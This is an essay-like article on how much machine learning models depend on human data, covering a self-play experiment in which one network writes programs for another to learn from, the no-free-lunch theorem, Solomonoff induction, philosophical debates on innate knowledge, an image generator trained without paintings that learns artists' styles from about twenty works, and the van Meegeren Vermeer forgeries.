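The programs use a language with eight instructions that act on a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. The researchers added ten shortcuts for common combinations of instructions. In the program `+[.++]`, the first plus sign raises a cell from 0 to 1. The brackets enclose a loop that repeats until the cell is 0. On each pass, the full stop outputs the cell's number and the two plus signs raise it by 2. The program outputs 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on up to 255, then wraps round to 1 and continues. Every string of these symbols is a valid program, so even random typing produces some output.

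Both networks start with random weights. In each round, the first network, the generator, writes programs, and a computer runs them. The second network, the learner, trains to predict each number in the output from the numbers before it, as a language model does with tokens.

Computation cannot add information to its input, but it can produce data that a model can learn from. Bloem (2025) argues in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* that learning depends on structure rather than the amount of information. A string of random characters contains as much information as a string of its length can, but has no structure to learn. Running it through a program loses some of the information and adds patterns. A monkey hitting the keys of a typewriter would eventually produce the works of Shakespeare, but a monkey at a computer would get there sooner, because it would only have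 to type a program that prints them, and that program could be shorter than the works. Bloem passed random characters through neural networks with random weights and trained a model on the results. This helped the model predict data it had never trained on, including natural language and program code.

Only a small share of all programs produce anything useful, so Cowsik and colleagues rewarded the generator for finding them. They first considered rewarding programs whose output the learner predicted badly. But random numbers are the hardest to predict, so the generator could have earned the reward by adding them to its output. The reward they chose compares two lists of numbers, each with one entry for every weight in the learner:

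reward = |*g*₁*d*₁ + *g*₂*d*₂ + *g*₃*d*₃ + …|

Here *g*₁ is how fast the learner's error on the program's output would change if the learner's first weight increased, and *d*₁ is how far that weight has moved since the halfway point of the training so far, after some rescaling. Suppose the learner has only two weights, and only the first has moved, by 3. If the learner already predicts the output well, the *g* values are near 0 and the generator's reward is close to 0. If the *g* values are 0 and 5, the reward is 0 because the error depends only on the weight that has not moved. If they are −2 and 0, the reward is 6, and moving the first weight further in the same direction would reduce the error. The generator therefore gets the most reward for output that the learner cannot yet predict but that builds on what it has been learning.

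### What the learner could predict

Computers store text, pictures and sound as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, so Cowsik and colleagues could test the same model on all of them. They measured its error in bits per byte, where lower is better. A model that gives all 256 values the same probability scores 8. The table gives results for learners with 1 million weights. In the second column of results, the training programs were random strings of symbols. In the third, the researchers rewarded the generator for the opposite of what they wanted.

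| Test data | Self-play | Random programs | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 | 10.62 |
| Program code in C | 4.16 | 7.92 | 10.60 |
| Small photographs | 5.96 | 7.83 | 10.59 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 | 11.00 |
| Speech recordings | 2.27 | 3.93 | 7.67 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | 10.57 |

Self-play clearly taught the learner something that applies to natural data, but it did not teach it English. A score of 5.34 is equivalent to choosing among about 40 equally likely characters, and a predictor that knew only how often each character occurs in English would need fewer than 5 bits. The score for melodies is less impressive than it looks, because the format uses the same byte whenever a note continues, so repeating recent bytes is often right. Although the learner's weights did not change during the test, it saw the earlier part of each text or recording before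 predicting the next byte, and could pick up from it which characters were common.

Larger learners and longer training reduced the error further, at a fairly predictable rate. For text, ten times as much computation removed about a quarter of the error above a certain minimum. Learners trained on random programs improved much more slowly, even though random sampling could produce any program the generator could write.

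The researchers also compared self-play with data designed to resemble language. They generated artificial grammars at random, each a set of rules for replacing symbols with strings of symbols, and trained learners on the strings these produced. These learners did better than self-play on text and code but worse on pictures, music and speech, because the grammars supplied assumptions that suit language but not other kinds of data.

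### Fibonacci numbers and sums

Cowsik and colleagues searched the generator's programs for five kinds of mathematical sequence. By round 512, the generator had written programs for all five, including the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5...), in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Among 164 million random programs, equivalent to about 160,000 rounds, they found only the simplest kind, sequences like 1, 3, 5, 7.

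Like AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences, these are rediscoveries made without access to an original. However, the researchers helped by providing shortcuts. The program that outputs 1, 3, 9, 27 uses one that triples a number and puts the result in the next cell. The random programs could use the same shortcuts, so the shortcuts do not explain the difference between the two methods, but they do make it less remarkable that such a short program exists.

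The learner could also work out a rule from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In one test, each example consisted of two numbers and their sum, with sums above 255 wrapping round, so 200 and 100 gave 44. At first the learner mostly predicted common bytes. Then it copied earlier numbers, and when this failed, its probabilities spread out over many answers. It got the last four binary digits of the sum right after about four examples, and the first four after about eight. It also learned to reverse strings and to look up pairs with nearly 100% accuracy. Learners trained on random programs showed little of this ability, and those trained on grammars were good only at looking up pairs.

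The addition test has 65,025 possible pairs of numbers, so eight examples cannot work as a lookup table. They do not determine the rule either, just as the three number pairs did not determine a straight line. The learner arrived at addition because its training on programs had given it an inductive bias towards it.

### What the researchers supplied

No natural data changed the weights of either network, but some did influence the experiment. The researchers chose the settings, such as the learning rate, that gave the lowest error on web text and DNA. They call this limited leakage, which seems fair, since a few settings cannot hold much information about English. They also tried several rewards before choosing one, and based their shortcuts on programs that people write. The reward strongly affected the results in the table. When the researchers reversed it, the learner did worse than random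 guessing on every kind of data except speech.

The largest model had fewer than 25 million weights. The version of Llama that can reproduce *Harry Potter* has nearly 3,000 times as many, and it is unknown whether the improvement continues at that size.

Most methods that researchers call data-free are much less strict. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a model write instructions for itself and then answer them, while a second trained model scored the answers. The resulting model beat the original in 40.6% of comparisons, almost the same as the 40.9% for a version trained on a set of existing instructions. (The original would win a third of comparisons against itself, since the rest are ties and losses.) But they started from Llama 3.2, which had already trained on an enormous amount of human text, so "data-free" means only that the last stage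 of training used no additional data. Such results show that a model can improve on what it has learned from people, but not what it could have learned without human text.

### Shared structure and particular facts

Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing structure that many sources of data share from facts about one particular world. Bloem gives the example that in most strings, a character that is common near the start is also common near the end. A model can learn this from almost any data and apply it to a language it wasn't trained on. But the common characters differ from one source to the next, and a model can learn them only from that source's data.

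The researchers express the distinction as a formula for a model's error:

error = *E* + *A* / *N*ᵅ + *B* / *F*ᵝ + *C* / *S*ᵞ

*E* is the error that no model could avoid, *N* is the number of weights, *F* is the amount of information about particular facts, and *S* is the amount of shared structure the model has had the chance to learn. The other letters are constants. Training on natural data raises both *F* and *S*, while self-play raises only *S*. Suppose that for some collection of text, *E* is 1 bit, missing facts add 2 bits, missing structure adds 3 bits, and the network is so large that its size doesn't matter. Self-play could then reduce the error from 6 bits towards 3 bits, but never below.

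The evidence for this formula is indirect. With more self-play, error fell about as fast as other researchers have found it does in training on natural data. Cowsik and colleagues cautiously take this as a sign that shared structure accounts for an important part of what models gain from natural data. But these rates describe how fast the error approaches its floor, not how low the floor is, and the published figures come from different models and formats.

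The distinction itself is sound, however. The generator's language contains a program that prints *Macbeth* and one for every possible misprint of it. Self-play might come across any of these programs, but the reward would not indicate which text Shakespeare wrote. Nor would it indicate the capital of France or the meaning of the word "dog". A model can therefore acquire some of its skill without using anyone's work, but everything specific to an author must come from that author's work or from something that describes or imitates it.

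### Why every learner needs assumptions

A small example shows why every learner needs assumptions. Three inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, have eight possible labellings. A learner sees the first two labels and has to guess the third. The table compares two methods, one that repeats the second label and one that guesses its opposite.

| Labels seen | Labellings still possible | Repeating is right for | Guessing the opposite is right for |
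|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000, 001 | 000 | 001 |
| 0, 1 | 010, 011 | 011 | 010 |
| 1, 0 | 100, 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 1, 1 | 110, 111 | 111 | 110 |

Each method is right for four of the eight labellings. Any other method must be too, because whatever the first two labels are, one of the two remaining labellings ends in 0 and the other in 1. The same argument holds with more inputs, because for any input the learner has not seen, exactly half of the labellings that fit the data give it the label 1.

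This is the simplest case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. According to the theorem, every learning method has an error of one half on inputs it has not seen, when averaged over all possible ways the labels could depend on the inputs. Choosing a method by looking at the data does not help. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) points out that a scientist who chooses among a fixed set of methods is also carrying out a learning method, so the theorem applies to the scientist too.

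The usual reply is that the average is the wrong measure. Giving all eight labellings the same weight assumes that each label comes from a separate coin toss, in which case nobody could learn anything. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) concludes that learning is possible only if one excludes such artificial cases. Wolpert answers that anyone who excludes them must justify doing so. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, think this misplaces the burden of proof, because equal weighting is also an assumption about the world, and Wolpert has not justified it.

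They accept a weaker claim that needs no average: for every method that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another method does well. Such a situation is easy to construct for Cowsik and colleagues' learner. A program could run the trained learner and always output the byte to which the learner gives the lowest probability. The learner would predict this sequence very badly, though anyone who had the program could predict it perfectly.

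Sterkenburg and Grünwald deny that this leaves all methods equally unjustified. Most standard methods, they argue, take two inputs, the data and a model that represents the user's assumptions, and one can prove that a method does well relative to that model. The program that fitted a line to three number pairs is an example. If the true rule is a straight line through zero, the program will find it, whereas a program that looked for the worst-fitting line would not. Whether a straight line is a reasonable assumption depends on what the numbers measure, which the user may know something about. That knowledge came from earlier learning with its own assumptions, which need justification too, and so on. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this does not defeat scepticism about learning in general. But people can investigate whether these numbers follow a line, even though nobody can investigate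 whether the world as a whole is suitable for learning.

### Solomonoff's preference for short programs

The most ambitious reply to the theorem is to make an assumption so weak that it excludes almost nothing. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that assumes only that some computer program, perhaps with random input, produces the data. It considers every program and gives shorter ones more weight:

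*M*(*x*) = sum of 2^(−length of *p*) over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

Here *x* is the data so far, and the method predicts the next symbol by comparing the value of *M* for each possible continuation. Each additional bit halves a program's weight. If the shortest program that continues a pattern is ten bits shorter than the shortest one that breaks it, the first has 1,024 times the weight of the second. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) traces half of this idea to Epicurus, who advocated keeping every theory that explains the observations equally well. The other half is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories.

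Suppose a source of data has weight *w*. *M* adds up the contributions of all programs, so it assigns any sequence at least *w* times the probability that the source assigns. The method's total error, measured in bits, is therefore at most log₂(1/*w*) more than that of someone who knew the source from the start. If *w* is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the excess is at most 100 bits, even over a billion predictions.

Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff induction* that the method still needs assumptions. No computer can carry it out. Any predictor that a computer can run will fail on the sequence whose next symbol is always the one the predictor gives the lower probability, as in the example with the trained learner. A computer can approximate Solomonoff's predictions, but we can't know how close an approximation is, and every approximation loses the guarantee.

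The weights also depend on the programming language. In a language with a one-symbol command for printing *Macbeth*, the play would count as one of the simplest texts. Advocates reply that switching languages changes a program's length by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg also doubts that the guarantee depends on the preference for short programs. Its proof requires only that *w* be greater than zero, so any other set of positive weights would give a guarantee of the same kind.

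The random programs in Cowsik and colleagues' comparison follow Solomonoff's scheme. Each symbol is one of 19, including one that ends the program, so each additional symbol makes a program 19 times less likely. Learners trained on these programs did poorly, which fits Sterkenburg's view that covering every program gives little practical guidance. This does not refute Solomonoff, since a small network trained on a sample of programs is far from his ideal predictor. But the reward made the difference in practice, and it adds an assumption about which programs are worth learning from.

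### Meno's question and innate knowledge

Long before there were learning programs, philosophers disagreed about what a learner must start with. In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can search for what virtue is without already knowing it. Fordham University's *Meno's Paradox* presents this as a dilemma in which someone who knows the answer cannot look for it, and someone who does not know it would not recognise it. Socrates replies that we have latent knowledge that questioning can bring out, and demonstrates this by leading an uneducated slave to solve a geometry problem. He suggests that the soul learned everything before birth. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, he adds that because everything in nature is related, someone who has recollected one thing can go on to discover the rest.

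The generator faced a similar problem, because it had to find programs that would help with natural data without any natural data to compare them with. Its reward avoided this problem by favouring programs that extended what the learner had partly learned. So a searcher needs a way to judge candidates, but need not already know the answer. The experiment does not support the idea that the knowledge was there before the search. It also does not help with Meno's own example, because the next byte shows whether the learner's prediction was right, but nothing comparable tests a proposed definition of virtue.

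The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness* describes the later debate as one between nativists, who think that the mind has some ideas or knowledge by nature, and empiricists, who lean towards a blank slate that perception fills. Cowsik and colleagues call their random starting point a *tabula rasa*, or blank slate. John Locke, whom most people associate with the phrase, compared the mind to white paper, but he did not deny that it has natural abilities, such as comparing and combining ideas. The untrained networks were blank in Locke's sense because they contained no knowledge of any data but had a design and a training procedure. Their success is therefore compatible with his view, while the no-free-lunch theorem counts against a slate so blank that it has no tendencies.

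The experiment is consistent with Locke's view that knowledge comes from experience. The learner predicted speech without having trained on any sound, but it did have experience of program output and of the earlier part of each recording. The experiment also shows that experience of one thing can prepare a learner for something quite different. It cannot show what human infants know at birth, since evolution shaped their brains and nothing similar shaped the networks.

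In reply to Locke, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz compared the mind to a block of marble whose veins already mark out the figure of Hercules, though a sculptor still has to work to uncover it. Self-play seems to give a network a similar kind of initial structure. When Cowsik and colleagues then trained their largest model on natural sounds, it needed about 320 million bytes to finish learning, compared with 496 million for a network with random weights. The difference in error between the two was much smaller by the end of training, so self-play mainly reduced the amount of natural data needed.

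Leibniz argued for innate knowledge mainly from necessary truths, such as those of arithmetic. Experience can show that two and two have always made four, but not that they must. The experiment does not bear on this argument, because the learner usually adds correctly after eight examples, but this is no evidence that it understands why the sums must be true. Horizon of Reason's *innate ideas* concludes that Locke failed to show that innate knowledge is incoherent, but that this does not prove that we have any.

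In the 1970s, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a basic concept, meaning one that is not composed of others. He held that learning a concept means forming and testing a hypothesis about what it applies to. Someone learning "red" would have to test the hypothesis that the word applies to red things, which they could not formulate without already having the concept. Fodor concluded that all basic concepts are innate and that we learn only combinations of them.

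The generator fits this picture well. It discovered the Fibonacci numbers, but its language could already express them as a combination of instructions that the researchers had supplied. The learner fits less well, because it does not formulate hypotheses. Training adjusts its weights gradually, and eventually it can add. A follower of Fodor could answer that the network's design fixed from the start which functions it could compute, and that addition was one of them. But by that standard every child is born with the concept of a carburettor, since every child could acquire it, and "innate" means no more than "learnable". The experiment leaves open whether the learner has a concept of addition at all, and if it does not, Fodor's argument does not apply to it.

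## An image generator that had never seen a painting

If everything specific to an artist must come from that artist's work, or from something that describes or imitates it, how much of the work does a model need? In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) tested this by training an image generator on about 9 million photographs, from which they had removed nearly all art. They then trained it further on 9 to 50 paintings by a single artist, and it made new pictures in that artist's style.

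### How the researchers kept art out

The photographs came from a large collection called SA-1B. Photographs often contain art by accident, such as a tapestry or a logo, so Ren and colleagues first removed every one whose caption contained a word such as "painting", "sketch" or "cubism". They then used CLIP, a program that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, to remove photographs that matched such words too closely. The limit was strict enough to exclude a photograph of a man painting. They trained a model on the remaining 9.11 million photographs and called it Blank Canvas Diffusion.

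One of the researchers looked through 10,000 random photographs from the unfiltered collection and found art in 315. In 10,000 from the filtered collection, the researcher found art in 71 or 72 (the paper gives both figures). More than half of these showed sculptures and three showed drawings, but none showed a painting. At that rate, about 65,000 of the 9.11 million pictures in the filtered collection still have some art in them. Some may show paintings, since a sample of 10,000 would miss a thousand paintings about a third of the time. By comparison, Ren and colleagues estimate that the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the art-trained generator whose design they followed, included more than 191 million pictures with art in them.

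Knowledge of art could also have entered the generator through its text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, so its numbers for "impressionism" may reflect what impressionist paintings look like. Ren and colleagues instead used BERT, a language model trained only on text. BERT may have learned that Van Gogh painted sunflowers, but its training didn't connect those words to images.

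To check whether Blank Canvas Diffusion could already paint like Van Gogh, they searched for a prompt that would produce his style, using a method that adjusts the numbers representing a made-up word and leaves the image generator's weights unchanged. The method worked with Stable Diffusion but failed with Blank Canvas Diffusion, which is good evidence, though not proof, that it could not already imitate him.

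### Learning a style from about twenty paintings

Ren and colleagues chose 17 artists, including Monet, Hokusai, Picasso and Warhol, and picked an average of about 22 paintings by each that were consistent in colour, brushwork and content. For each artist they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Training reduced this error:

error = ‖*g*(*x*, *C*′) − *n*‖² + 50 · ‖*g*(*x*, *C*) − *f*(*x*, *C*)‖²

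Here *x* is a painting with noise *n* added, and *C* is a caption that describes what the painting shows, such as a riverside path. *C*′ is the same caption followed by "in the style of sks art", where "sks" is a made-up word. *f* is the original model's estimate of the noise, and *g* is its estimate with the adapter.

The first term, the usual training error of a diffusion model, trains the model to restore the painting when the prompt mentions the style. The second term penalises any change in the model's estimate when the prompt does not mention the style, so "a riverside path" alone should still give a photograph. Together, the two terms train the model to associate the made-up word with whatever distinguishes the paintings from photographs of similar scenes. Without the second term, an automatic style-similarity score fell from 0.29 to 0.14.

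Diffusion models trained on a hundred faces mostly copied them, so an adapter trained on 22 paintings might do the same. Training took 1,000 steps with five pictures each, so the adapter processed each painting about 230 times. But it did not have to learn to make pictures from scratch, and Ren and colleagues reduced overfitting by attaching it to only one part of the network. The prompts also asked for scenes that were unlikely to be in the paintings, such as people kayaking among lotus flowers. But the researchers do not report a count of near copies, and a model that can build pictures from patches might reproduce individual brushstrokes.

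### How the pictures compared with those of art-trained models

In a user study, 42 people saw three works by an artist and chose which of two generated pictures better matched the artist's style. The table shows how often they preferred Blank Canvas Diffusion with its adapter. In some trials the models made new pictures, and in others they restyled an existing photograph. The restyling figures are from the version Ren and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, which has the same main results.

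| Compared with | Task | Preferred Blank Canvas with adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, prompted with the artist's name | new pictures | 76.2% |
| StyleAligned on Stable Diffusion | new pictures | 31.5% |
| Stable Diffusion with the same kind of adapter | restyled photographs | 52.6% |
| StyleAligned on Stable Diffusion | restyled photographs | 34.8% |
| StyleAligned on Blank Canvas Diffusion | restyled photographs | 67.0% |

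The first result is less impressive than it looks. The adapter had trained on a consistent selection of an artist's paintings, while Stable Diffusion was given only the artist's name, and an artist like Picasso painted in several very different styles. When both models had an adapter, the comparison was fairer and the raters were almost evenly split. Once a model had the right twenty or so paintings, training on millions of other artworks seems to have added little.

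StyleAligned takes the style from a single reference picture without training the model further. It won both of its comparisons on Stable Diffusion but works much worse on Blank Canvas Diffusion. So earlier training on art helps a model pick up a style from one example, perhaps because the model has already learned many similar styles. That earlier training matters much less when the model is trained further on twenty examples.

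Ren and colleagues also used an approximate method to find the training pictures that had contributed most to an output. For a picture in the style of Picasso, the five highest-ranked paintings all ranked above every photograph. For pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top matches were photographs. The method ranks influence on the whole picture, including the scene it shows, so this result does not mean that the photographs supplied Lichtenstein's style.

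They trained another adapter on 11 works by the painter Alan Kenny, with his permission, and showed him the results. Kenny recognised his way of shading landscapes and shapes, and thought that people who knew his work would too. He called the compositions weak, but said "there is an originality" to some of the pictures.

Eleven works is far fewer than a generator needs to imitate an artist from its general training data alone. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many pictures three versions of Stable Diffusion needed. Training many models with different numbers of pictures by one artist would have cost millions of dollars, so they compared artists within the same model. For each of hundreds of artists, they counted the pictures in the training data, generated 1,000 new ones, and measured how similar the two groups were. Similarity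 rose sharply between 200 and 600 training pictures, depending on the model and on whether they tested art styles or faces. The method assumes that all artists are about equally easy to imitate.

Verma and colleagues suggest that a claim of imitation is less likely to be true if the training data contains fewer of the artist's pictures than this. That is reasonable for a generator as released, but anyone with twenty of the artist's pictures can add an adapter for that artist's style in an afternoon, even if the developer left out every artist who had not agreed. Ren and colleagues recognise that their result therefore helps less with consent than the title "Opt-In Art" implies.

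### Painting styles without any paintings

In *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data*, Abrahamsen and Yao (2023) had already tried to do without paintings. They trained their program only on photographs they had taken themselves, so something else had to make the results look like paintings.

The system used a simulated paintbrush for most of this work. One network receives a photograph and chooses a limited number of brushstrokes, including where each begins and which way it runs, and the simulated brush paints them. A second network tries to reconstruct the photograph from the painting, and both networks are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. With unlimited strokes, the first network could copy the photograph pixel by pixel. Because it has only a few, it must find strokes that represent the things in the picture clearly enough for the second network to recover them.

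Another term in the error keeps the painting fairly close to the photograph. Without it, the program painted light areas dark and dark areas light about half the time, since a negative is just as easy to decode. The researchers could combine this procedure with a second one, which takes the colours and textures of one photograph as "inspiration", applies them to another, and then paints the result.

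Abrahamsen and Yao call this objective proof that the model does not plagiarise human styles. The proof is sound as far as the training data go. But people designed the brush, and the idea that a painting should represent its subject with few strokes comes from people who knew what paintings are. Some human knowledge came in through the design, as it did through the rules and search procedure of AlphaGo Zero. The method also does not guarantee that a style is new, because the program might arrive, without copying, at one that painters already use. Abrahamsen and Yao do not claim that the method matches a human artist's sense of beauty.

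Such a program can produce a style, but it cannot aim for Van Gogh's, just as self-play could not single out the text of *Macbeth*.

### One master or many

In his *Sixth Discourse*, a 1774 lecture to art students, the painter Joshua Reynolds argued that artists depend on their predecessors all their lives. "By imitation only," he said, "variety, and even originality of invention is produced." If painters could not use what earlier painters had worked out, art would always have to start again. Raphael's first works were hard to tell from those of his teacher Perugino, but he went on to study Michelangelo's outlines, Leonardo's colours and the remains of antiquity. Reynolds thought Raphael became a model for other artists by learning from so many models.

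Reynolds had little respect for painters who imitate one master. They tend to pick up his manner, the peculiarities by which people recognise him, and Reynolds thought these were generally defects. An adapter trained on one painter's work does what he warned against. By his standard, a generator trained on millions of artworks is better trained than one that has seen only photographs and the work of a single painter who agreed to it. His view is a problem for anyone who hopes that models will become both more original and less dependent on artists who never consented.

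However, Reynolds thought that a student with many works to learn from must also judge which parts of them are worth imitating. Ordinary training involves no such judgement, since it reduces the error on whatever pictures the developer supplies, good or bad. In their experiment, Ren and colleagues chose the pictures themselves.

The poet T. S. Eliot (1919), in *Tradition and the Individual Talent*, likewise held that a poet cannot form himself wholly on "one or two private admirations". He thought the most individual parts of a poet's work may be those in which dead poets are most present. But he also thought a new work has to change, if only slightly, how existing works relate to each other. In his view, a work that merely conformed would not be new, and so would not be a work of art.

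Most adapter pictures probably fail this test, since they are meant to conform. The user study could not have found an exception, because the raters had to choose the picture that best matched the reference works. A picture that departed from Matisse in an interesting way would have lost votes for doing so.

### What to take from a model

The poet Edward Young, in *Conjectures on Original Composition* (1759), took the opposite side from Reynolds. He distinguished imitating nature, which produces originals, from imitating authors, which only duplicates what readers already have. He thought great examples harm later writers by intimidating them. He still wanted writers to learn from Homer, but by imitating "not the Composition, but the Man", which meant going to nature as Homer did instead of borrowing from the *Iliad*.

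An adapter does the reverse, because it trains on finished paintings and their captions, without any information about what the painter was looking at or trying to do. Abrahamsen and Yao's program is closer to Young's advice, because it starts from a view of the world and has to work out how to paint it. But Young also thought that an original "grows, it is not made", and he probably wouldn't have said this of a program with an error function.

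Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), tried to explain how artists can learn from great works without merely repeating them. He defined genius as a talent for producing something for which no definite rule can be given. A work of genius must be original, but because nonsense can be original too, it must also serve as a model for others. When another genius follows the model, it awakens his own originality and he produces a new rule. Less gifted people imitate it by drawing rules from the genius's works and forming a school, or at worst ape it, copying even its faults.

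An adapter does what Kant expected schools to do once an artist's works existed. It extracts a regularity from a painter's works and applies it to new scenes. Kant denied only that one could have inferred the new rule from earlier principles or examples, so he isn't refuted by a few extra weights that apparently capture a painter's style. The experiment fits this well. The researchers could not get the model to produce Van Gogh's style until they added an adapter, which needed only about twenty paintings.

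This is not a strong test of Kant because the generator learned from photographs, while Van Gogh had seen many paintings. A better test would be to train a generator on all the art made before Van Gogh and see whether it ever produced something like his style. If it often did, his rule would have been easier to infer from earlier art than Kant's account allows.

Kant also wrote that learning is nothing but imitation. On this view, even Newton differed only in degree from a hard-working apprentice, because others could learn every step he took. "Imitation" in this sense is much broader than copying, since Newton's discoveries did not resemble a source that explained them. A critic who quotes Kant to show that learning models are copyists would have to call Newton a copyist too.

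### The first art had no art to copy

Art has not always existed, so somebody must have made the first work without any art to imitate. This is an argument against Reynolds's claim that nobody can be an artist without imitating other painters.

The argument refutes the claim that art always needs earlier art, but not Reynolds's other claim that "nothing can come of nothing". The first artists had no earlier art, but they could look at animals and make marks with their hands and tools. So the argument doesn't support the idea that anyone can create without having perceived anything.

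It is also doubtful that there was a first artist in the ordinary sense. People may have scratched lines and decorated tools for many generations before anyone made what we would call a picture. Each generation could have learned from the one before, just as every speaker of French learned it from somebody although French did not always exist. Reynolds allowed for something like this when he said that nobody ever invented an art and perfected it at the same time. His view still holds if we read it as a claim about developed art. Eliot counted the cave artists of the late Ice Age as part of the tradition, and their skill suggests that they had predecessors too.

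Young drew a different conclusion from the same fact. He argued that the first ancient writers deserve no credit for their originality because they "could not be Imitators", whereas modern writers can choose whether to imitate. If he is right, Abrahamsen and Yao's proof would clear their program of plagiarism, but the program would deserve no credit for not copying art it had never seen. But Young is too strict if he means that the first artists deserve no credit at all, since they could have made no art.

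The argument doesn't explain why the first artists made any art. Blank Canvas Diffusion was trained on photographs showing far more of the world than any Ice Age hunter saw, but it made only pictures that looked like photographs because its training rewarded nothing else. Abrahamsen and Yao got paintings from photographs by adding a brush and a reason to use it sparingly. Perhaps the first artists also needed a purpose and a medium more than they needed examples, but two computer experiments can only suggest this.

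### Whether learning a style from twenty paintings is copying

To paint in a given artist's style, the generator needed millions of photographs to learn what houses, trees and people look like, and roughly twenty of the artist's paintings to learn how the artist painted them. It did not need other artists' paintings, except perhaps the few that the filter missed. Painting may also have influenced it somewhat through the photographs, since Ren and colleagues concede that photographers choose composition and lighting with beauty in mind, though photographs contain no brushstrokes like Derain's.

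The adapter copied the style by the definition of copying used here, because its pictures resemble the artist's work in style and the artist's paintings explain the resemblance. This dependence was hypothetical in the earlier example of one illustrator's drawings, but Blank Canvas Diffusion could not paint like Van Gogh until it had an adapter trained on his work.

The adapter also learned, because it applied the style to scenes outside its training data. Similarly, an art student who studies twenty Derain paintings and then paints her own street in the same way has learned to copy his style. She has not copied any of his paintings, and neither has the adapter unless it reproduces one. If she is open about what she did, few people would accuse her of anything worse than a lack of originality. She would be a forger only if she passed the picture off as his.

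The student and the adapter copied the same thing, but the student's copying could be called harmless because it is slow, while an adapter can turn out thousands of pictures in a day. Reynolds noticed that a peculiar style often pleases only because it is new, and loses its value when it stops being new. An artist whose style is suddenly everywhere may therefore lose something even if nobody reproduces any of her pictures. This difference in the amount of copying and its effects is a good reason to treat the two cases differently in law or custom.

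## A forged Vermeer and a rewritten Don Quixote

The Dutch painter Han van Meegeren passed his pictures off as another artist's, usually Vermeer's, unlike a student who openly paints in Derain's style. His *Supper at Emmaus*, finished in 1937, copied no existing Vermeer, yet experts admired it as a genuine Vermeer until he confessed. In a story by Jorge Luis Borges, the fictional writer Pierre Menard does almost the reverse by producing passages identical to *Don Quixote* without transcribing them. Philosophers have used both cases to argue about how much a work's origin matters.

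### How van Meegeren made a new Vermeer

Critics had refused to recognise van Meegeren as an important painter, and he wanted revenge. According to the philosopher Denis Dutton in *Artistic Crimes*, van Meegeren planned to have them praise a forged Vermeer and then reveal that he had painted it. They would have to admit either that their judgement was fallible, perhaps about his other work too, or that he was as great as Vermeer.

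He chose a kind of picture that art historians had long hoped to find. Vermeer is famous for quiet domestic scenes, but he also left a biblical painting and a mythological one. *Mieux que l'original* (Keazor, 2013) explains that the hope for more such works made scholars less sceptical when one appeared. Van Meegeren took the composition from Caravaggio, which suited what scholars then believed about Vermeer. Simon Dickinson's *Han van Meegeren and the fake Vermeers* describes how he painted on a seventeenth-century canvas using pigments mixed with phenol formaldehyde, the material of Bakelite, and baked the picture so that the paint hardened and cracked like old paint.

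Abraham Bredius, an authority on Dutch painting, called the result "the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer of Delft". The buyer paid the equivalent of £52,000, according to the New Statesman (2021), and van Meegeren decided to keep forging instead of revealing the trick. One of his later Vermeers reached the Nazi leader Hermann Göring. After the war the Dutch authorities arrested van Meegeren for selling a national treasure to the enemy, and he defended himself by confessing that he had painted it himself. To prove it, he painted another "Vermeer" under police guard, according to Essential Vermeer. Some critics still refused to believe him, but later measurements of lead and radium in the paint confirmed his story.

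### The argument that only the visible object counts

The confession did not change a single brushstroke. The writer Arthur Koestler concluded that whether a picture is original or forged is irrelevant to its aesthetic qualities, and that anyone who prefers a poor original to an excellent forgery is confused or a snob. Philosophers call the view behind this formalism: only what one can see or hear in a work counts towards its aesthetic value. Negrich (2011), in *Philosophy of Art Forgeries*, gives the usual argument for it:

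1. Two works cannot differ aesthetically unless people can perceive a difference between them.
2. People cannot perceive a difference between an original and a deceptive forgery of it.
3. Therefore the original and the forgery do not differ aesthetically.

This version is about exact copies, and the *Supper at Emmaus* was not a copy of another painting. But a formalist can compare the painting before and after the confession. It is the same object, so it cannot look different in itself. If people liked it less afterwards, a formalist will say that the news influenced them. The art historian Bernard Berenson described how strong this influence is, writing that once someone pronounces the word "forgery", "we actually see the object as less and less beautiful" (quoted in The Art Newspaper, 2006).

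Alfred Lessing (1965), in *What is wrong with a forgery?*, accepts most of this. He thinks that aesthetic value is beauty, that beauty depends only on form, and that van Meegeren's forgeries are beautiful. In his view, someone who had never heard of either painter, and did not care who they were, would be especially well placed to judge the painting. The critics who praised it should even have been proud, because they judged it without letting its history distract them.

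But Lessing doesn't think this makes van Meegeren Vermeer's equal. Part of Vermeer's greatness is that he created a new style, whereas van Meegeren learned that style from finished examples. The forgery lacks originality, which Lessing regards as an achievement in the history of art and not as a visible quality of the canvas. The music theorist Leonard Meyer, whom Dutton quotes, made a similar point about Beethoven's late style. Others can perhaps compose in that style again, but doing so would not be the same achievement.

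Lessing's requirement is stricter than the independence Kronfeldner asks for. Suppose a painter in 1937 had arrived at Vermeer's style without ever seeing a Dutch painting. She would owe nothing to Vermeer, so Kronfeldner could call her original. But she would be nearly three centuries too late to change the history of painting. Van Meegeren's style meets neither requirement, since he took it from Vermeer and was just as late.

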